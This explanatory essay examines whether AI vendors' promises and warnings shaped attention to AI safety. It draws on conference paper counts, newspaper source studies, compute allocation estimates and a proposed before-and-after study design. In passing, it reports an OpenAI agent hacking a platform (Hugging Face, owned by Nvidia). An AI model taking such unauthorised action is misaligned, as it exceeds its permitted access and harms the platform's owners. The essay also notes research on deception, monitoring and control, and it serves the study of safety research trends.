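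When Huang talks about risk, he fits a different category, one close to Normalcy. In Scotland he compared AI with an omelette and said that existing rules and ordinary engineering would be enough to handle the risks. So he described AI as revolutionary when he spoke of its benefits and familiar when he spoke of its hazards. Arie Rip noticed the same habit among nanotechnology's promoters. Readers using the framework will catch this only if they classify each statement separately instead of giving the speaker one label.

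It cannot settle who is right. Morris describes extinction as extremely improbable, but Coxon and Huang disagreed about how likely it is. A statement can also be extreme and true. Morris herself criticizes Normalcy, the least extreme of the four, for underestimating how fast AI is changing and leaving people unprepared.

### Who was certain

Much of the dispute fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people who run the tests are less sure of a technology than its committed backers are. The people who test the strongest models work for the developers, and by November many of them were worried. Huang, who sold the developers their chips and did not run the experiments, put the risk at zero. A Senate committee that heard only from Huang would have come away more confident than one that heard only from the staff Axios described.

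Amodei and Altman do not fit this pattern. As managers with large commitments to the technology, they should be in the trough with Huang, yet they warned the United Nations about it. One explanation is that they hear their own researchers' concerns. Another is that developers profit from talk of danger, as critics had argued since 2023. Both could be true. Profit explains the staff's alarm less well, because the staff were asking for limits on what their employers could sell.

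Huang was also partly an insider. Nvidia develops its own AI systems and owns the platform that OpenAI's agent hacked, so its engineers could study at least one serious incident closely. He was not consistently certain, either. Within about two months, he advised companies to pace themselves, put the chance of disaster at zero, and promised to cut off an unsafe customer.

Nadella is the hardest case for any theory that explains executives' views of AI danger by what their companies sell. Microsoft rents out computing power and had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a slowdown would cost it money, much as it would cost Nvidia. He asked for a brake anyway. Microsoft also builds models and had years of access to OpenAI's, so he may have been closer to the experiments than Huang was, in which case his position would fit the trough. But he was an executive describing other people's tests,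 and would have been under the same pressure as Huang to sound sure.

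## Counts of attention to AI safety, 2017–2026

In January 2026 Huang argued that frightening people about AI would reduce the money available to make it safer. Vendors' critics think excitement is the problem, because people who expect a very powerful product soon put their effort into building and buying it rather than studying its dangers. If either is right, attention to safety should have suffered as such talk increased. Of the three kinds of attention (research, resources and regulation), research has the best yearly record. The counts begin in 2018 and 2019, soon after Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, so they cover nearly all the years in which language models became products.

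### Papers at three conferences

The clearest series covers the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers in the main programmes since 2019 from their titles and abstracts. The four classes were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general work on capabilities. The safety class was for work on the most advanced models and on misalignment, which means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions.

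Safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.2 percent in 2024 and 8.3 percent in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the total number of papers grew 4.4-fold, so safety's share grew 25-fold. If safety had kept its 2019 share, the 2026 conferences would have had about 40 safety papers.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, gives totals for the same conferences, from which the number of safety papers in the years between can be estimated:

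| Year | Accepted papers | Safety share | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 0.3% | 9 |
| 2023 | about 6,600 | 1.5% | about 100 |
| 2024 | about 8,900 | 4.2% | about 370 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 8.3% | 999 |

The last row covers two conferences instead of three because the researchers finished before NeurIPS met in 2026. This probably distorts safety's share very little, because that share has been similar at all three.

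The rise is more striking because the whole field also grew. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five did not meet in 2014. The number of papers on a subject had to grow about tenfold in that decade to keep the same share of the total.

The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much work on safety appears. A language model that sees only abstracts must also judge unclear cases, such as whether a paper is about dishonest models or models that make mistakes. If "safety" became a fashionable term after 2023, some authors will have put it in abstracts of work they would have done anyway, much as chip makers' ordinary progress came to count as nanotechnology. Relabelling alone could hardly produce a 25-fold rise, but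 nobody has measured how much relabelling occurred.

### Why other counts give other shares

Silva ran a second count with similar methods on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three devoted to AI ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The agreement between the two counts supports the upward trend, though their similar methods could produce the same errors in both.

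The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that maps scientific research, reports a figure that looks much lower. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. Yearly output of these articles roughly quadrupled over the period, growing by 312 percent.

Most of the difference from the conference count comes from the dates covered. ETO's data stop in 2023, when safety's share at the three conferences was 1.5 percent, so the conference figure is the lower of the two for that year. ETO also used a very broad definition, meant to capture anything commonly linked to safety or security, and trained a model to find matching articles. Its denominator is far larger too: if 45,000 articles are 2 percent, the total is more than two million, including many that apply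 AI to other subjects and have little reason to discuss its dangers.

A fourth count gives the highest overall share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them, or 12.5 percent, as work on safety and reliability, a category that includes bias, privacy and policy.

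| Count | What it covers | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conferences | 55,794 papers, 2019–2026 | Advanced models and misalignment | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva | 69,290 papers, 2020–2025 | Misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems | 3.1% overall, 6.4% in 2025 |
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Almost anything linked to safety or security | about 2% |
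| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers from 11 institutions, 2020–2025 | Safety and reliability, with bias, privacy and policy | 12.5% |

Someone could cite these figures to say that safety accounts for one paper in fifty or one in eight. Only the first two rows give shares for single years, so those are the rows to use for tracking change over time.

### What the totals hide

The 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences cover very different subjects:

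| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks, staging them to find faults, and safeguards | 783 | 34% |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Overseeing work that people cannot easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous abilities, monitoring, deception and control | 156 | 7% |
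| Everything else, including policy | 111 | 5% |

Most of these subjects are useful to a company that sells a chatbot, whether or not anyone fears catastrophe, because the company needs a model that follows instructions and does not give forbidden answers when a user tries to trick it. The 156 papers in the fifth row come closest to the dangers that the executives argued about in 2026, and they make up about 0.3 percent of all the papers accepted in eight years. That figure somewhat understates the relevant work, because interpretability research may also one day help to detect a deceptive model. Several subjects in the fifth row barely existed before 2023 and are now growing.

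Vendors did not write most of this work. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most a tenth of the total. Organisations and funders dedicated to safety did not account for the growth either. They were involved in 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 that the researchers could check in 2026. These are minimum figures, because the researchers searched for a fixed list of organisations and probably missed about a tenth of the links. Still, most of the new authors came from the ordinary machine-learning community.

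According to Strauss and colleagues, about 16 percent of company papers and 12 percent of university papers were on safety and reliability, with credit divided among co-authors. Company work concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. They also searched titles and abstracts for eight areas where products already in use could do harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 percent of company papers addressed any of these areas, compared with 6 percent of university papers.

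The gap between companies and universities is small, and the keywords were narrow. The medical search used words such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. But the same keywords were applied to both groups, and the breakdown by topic is more informative than the total. Companies published on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, at about twice the universities' rate. Without that topic, the companies' share falls to roughly 3 percent and the universities' to roughly 5 percent. Companies studied the errors that bother paying customers and largely left misinformation and medical uses to others.

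The higher share of safety in company publications is also weaker evidence of attention to safety than it seems, because companies choose what to publish. Suppose a laboratory publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others one year, then does the same work the next year but withholds half of the others to protect its lead. Safety's share of its publications rises from 20 to 33 percent, although the laboratory has done no more safety work. Strauss and colleagues found that publication declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

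The same problem affects comparisons between developers. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge the titles of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, contrary to the companies' reputations. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate site that the count missed. Another argued that developers seldom publish work that improves their main models, so no count of publications could show how they divide their effort.

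Some hazards gained much less attention than others. Only 11 percent of the safety papers in Silva's count mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, none made it central, and none named Black communities. Silva argues that the field's definition of catastrophe determines whose suffering counts as a safety problem. The method explains part of this result. The classifier had to give each paper a single class, and its instructions put discrimination under ethics, so a paper about racial bias in hiring software would almost never have counted as safety. But Silva notes that most of the safety frameworks developers have published, which set out when a company must add safeguards, also contain no trigger for discrimination. Nvidia's framework and that of the Canadian developer Cohere are exceptions.

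Safety overtook ethics in this count but does not appear to have displaced it. The three ethics conferences accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, and their share of all papers at the ten conferences rose slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3 percent. Safety grew much faster, mostly at the large technical conferences.

### Newspapers and the sources they quote

Journalists influence what legislators and funders hear about, and vendors supply much of journalists' material. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles centred on AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it focused more on benefits or costs, and agreed closely on most variables.

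Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. The balance depended heavily on the sources:

| Who the article quoted | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" sources here include university researchers describing tools they had built, as well as vendors. The figures don't prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter covering a new product will naturally call its maker and may have chosen the story because the product seemed promising, while a reporter investigating a harm will call the victims. Tone also varied by newspaper, with benefits dominating in 58 percent of the *Journal*'s articles and 29 percent of the *Post*'s. Some journalists supplied the criticism themselves.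 Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38 percent at the *New York Times* still emphasised costs, compared with 7 percent at the *Journal*.

Vicsek and colleagues studied articles from a year that ended five months before ChatGPT appeared. Half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, five mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Disappointment was more common than grand promises. The study therefore describes how vendors' optimism reached readers in a quiet period. The heads of the chatbot companies signed a warning about extinction from AI in 2023, and a count of articles from that year might find that sources with a stake in AI also made coverage more frightening.

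### Compute

If vendors' ambitions crowd out safety work, the effect is likely to appear in how they allocate compute, because a chip running a safety experiment cannot train a new model at the same time. Paper counts are less likely to show it, because a conference can accept a thousand more safety papers without rejecting papers on other topics.

Published figures on compute include both measurements and assumptions, which are easy to confuse. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would help the public follow how it allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, while research and development led by AI took about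 12 percent.

This is an estimate from a single week, and the safety figure relies on staff labelling their work as best they could. The company told investors in October that it plans its compute as one pool and does not account for individual workloads. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share does not measure its total effort on safety.

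The assumed figure comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a developer whose AI is advancing very quickly. The developer gives 50 percent of its compute to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, shares that Gan labels as assumed. Gan uses the model to examine whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Both percentages follow from judgements fed into the model, so they aren't evidence of what any company does.

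Gan's 5 percent is a share of all compute, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute. Gan's hypothetical developer uses 55 of every 100 units of compute for research, including 5 for safety, so safety gets 9 percent of its research compute. At Anthropic's 6 percent, safety would get 3.3 of those 55 units. Gan's developer therefore devotes about 1.5 times as large a share of research compute to safety as Anthropic, the only real developer that published a figure.

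Neither number can show whether safety's share is falling, because that requires figures from at least two dates. Gan reports from Anthropic's accounts that its quarterly spending on compute quadrupled to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. If safety had received 10 percent of research compute a year earlier, and research's share of total compute had not changed, safety's compute would have grown 2.4-fold while its share of research compute fell to 6 percent.

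Even a small share of a leading developer's compute is large compared with what outsiders have. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* estimates that Anthropic probably had the computing power of more than a million H100-type chips, a standard Nvidia model, at the end of 2025. If 60 percent of a million chips were used for research, and 6 percent of those for safety, safety would get 36,000 chips, compared with the roughly 2,300 that Nvidia's gift to British researchers might keep running.

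Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to monitor their models, but Gan observes that it reserves no compute for safety. It lacks even a compute pledge like the one OpenAI made in 2023, which outsiders could not check.

### Launches, investment and incidents

The simplest crowding-out claim is that money and excitement draw researchers towards building AI, so safety's share of their work falls. A test of this claim must allow for the delay between writing a paper and presenting it. Authors submit to ICLR in about September of the previous year, to ICML in January and to NeurIPS in May. The table lists the conference shares alongside events before the NeurIPS deadline and Nvidia's total sales in the quarter that ended the previous October, a rough measure of investment in AI.

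| Conference year | Safety share | Nvidia's quarterly sales | Events before the last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | $3.2 billion | OpenAI withholds its full GPT-2 model as too risky |
| 2023 | 1.5% | $5.9 billion | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | $18.1 billion | Statement on extinction, Bletchley summit |
| 2026 | 8.3% | $57.0 billion | Rapid growth in data centres and AI agents |

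The share of papers on AI safety rose through the largest investment boom in the technology's history, so the simple claim that vendors' promises draw attention away from safety is wrong by this measure. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracted ordinary readers from present harms.

Authors had submitted their 2026 papers by January, months before an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, so that incident cannot have caused safety's high share that year. Any effect should appear in 2027. In the table, safety's share grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. The 2024 conferences were the first whose authors had all submitted after ChatGPT's release, since ICLR's 2023 authors had submitted before it.

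However, several other things changed in those months. Researchers had a new product to examine, and public chatbot failures gave them problems to work on. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023, so university groups could study the internals of a capable model. Executives and scientists were warning of extinction, and new government institutes were recruiting. Any of these could have caused the jump, but only the warnings and some of the launch publicity are expectations in the sociologists' sense.

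Crowding-out could still have happened in ways these counts miss. Safety's share might have risen faster without the boom if companies hired away professors who would have trained safety researchers. Vendors' needs might have drawn work towards attacks on chatbots and away from control. The list of topics is consistent with this but does not prove it. Trends in money and compute might also have differed from the trend in papers, but one week of data from one company is too little to tell.

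### A study that could isolate vendors' influence

Researchers could separate vendors' influence from other influences by comparing attention to AI safety before and after major announcements. They would first choose the announcements by a rule fixed in advance, such as every new flagship model from five named developers since 2018. Before and after each one, they would count the hearings, bills and grant calls that concern AI hazards, and code press articles for tone and sources as Vicsek and colleagues did. They would count the same things for another heavily promoted technology, such as quantum computing, to estimate how attention would have changed without the announcements.

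If *A* is attention to AI hazards and *C* is attention to the hazards of the comparison technology, the estimated effect is

(*A* after − *A* before) − (*C* after − *C* before)

Suppose hearings on AI hazards rise from four to ten in the six months after a launch, while hearings on quantum computing's threat to encryption rise from three to five. The estimated effect of the launch is six minus two, or four extra hearings. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both subjects, such as a new Congress with more time for technology.

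The announcement must not affect the comparison group. Committees have a limited number of days, so a hearing on AI may replace one on quantum computing. If the announcement adds two AI hearings and removes one on quantum computing, the formula gives an effect of three when the true effect is two. The researchers could reduce this error by choosing a subject that a different committee handles.

Vendors also choose when to make announcements. A company may announce a model because the public is already excited or a vote is near, in which case attention would have risen anyway. Studying events scheduled long in advance, such as Nvidia's conference each spring, partly solves this problem. Another partial remedy is to repeat the analysis on random dates with no announcement. If effects appear on those dates too, the method is measuring a trend rather than the effect of announcements.

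Separating the effect of a promise from that of the product is harder because the two usually arrive together, but staggered launches offer a way to do it. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but to the European Union only in July. European politicians heard the same claims as American ones for almost four months before their voters could use the product. A rise in attention in Brussels during those months could not have come from people trying Bard, but it could have come from people using ChatGPT, which was already available in most of Europe.

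Each measure needs its own time window. Newspapers react within days and legislators within weeks or months, while a funder may take more than a year to issue a grant call and papers appear at least six months after the work begins. Longer windows include more unrelated launches and incidents, so the study's results would be most reliable for the press and least reliable for research. With perhaps a few dozen major announcements, the study could detect only large effects.

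The researchers would have to record which hazard each hearing, grant or article concerned to find out whether vendors redirect attention as well as raise or lower it. An announcement might shift hearings from biased hiring software to cyberattacks without changing their number, and a simple total would show no effect. They should also separate announcements that warn of danger from those that promise only benefits. If hearings on loss of control rise after the warnings but not after the other announcements, the warnings are probably responsible.
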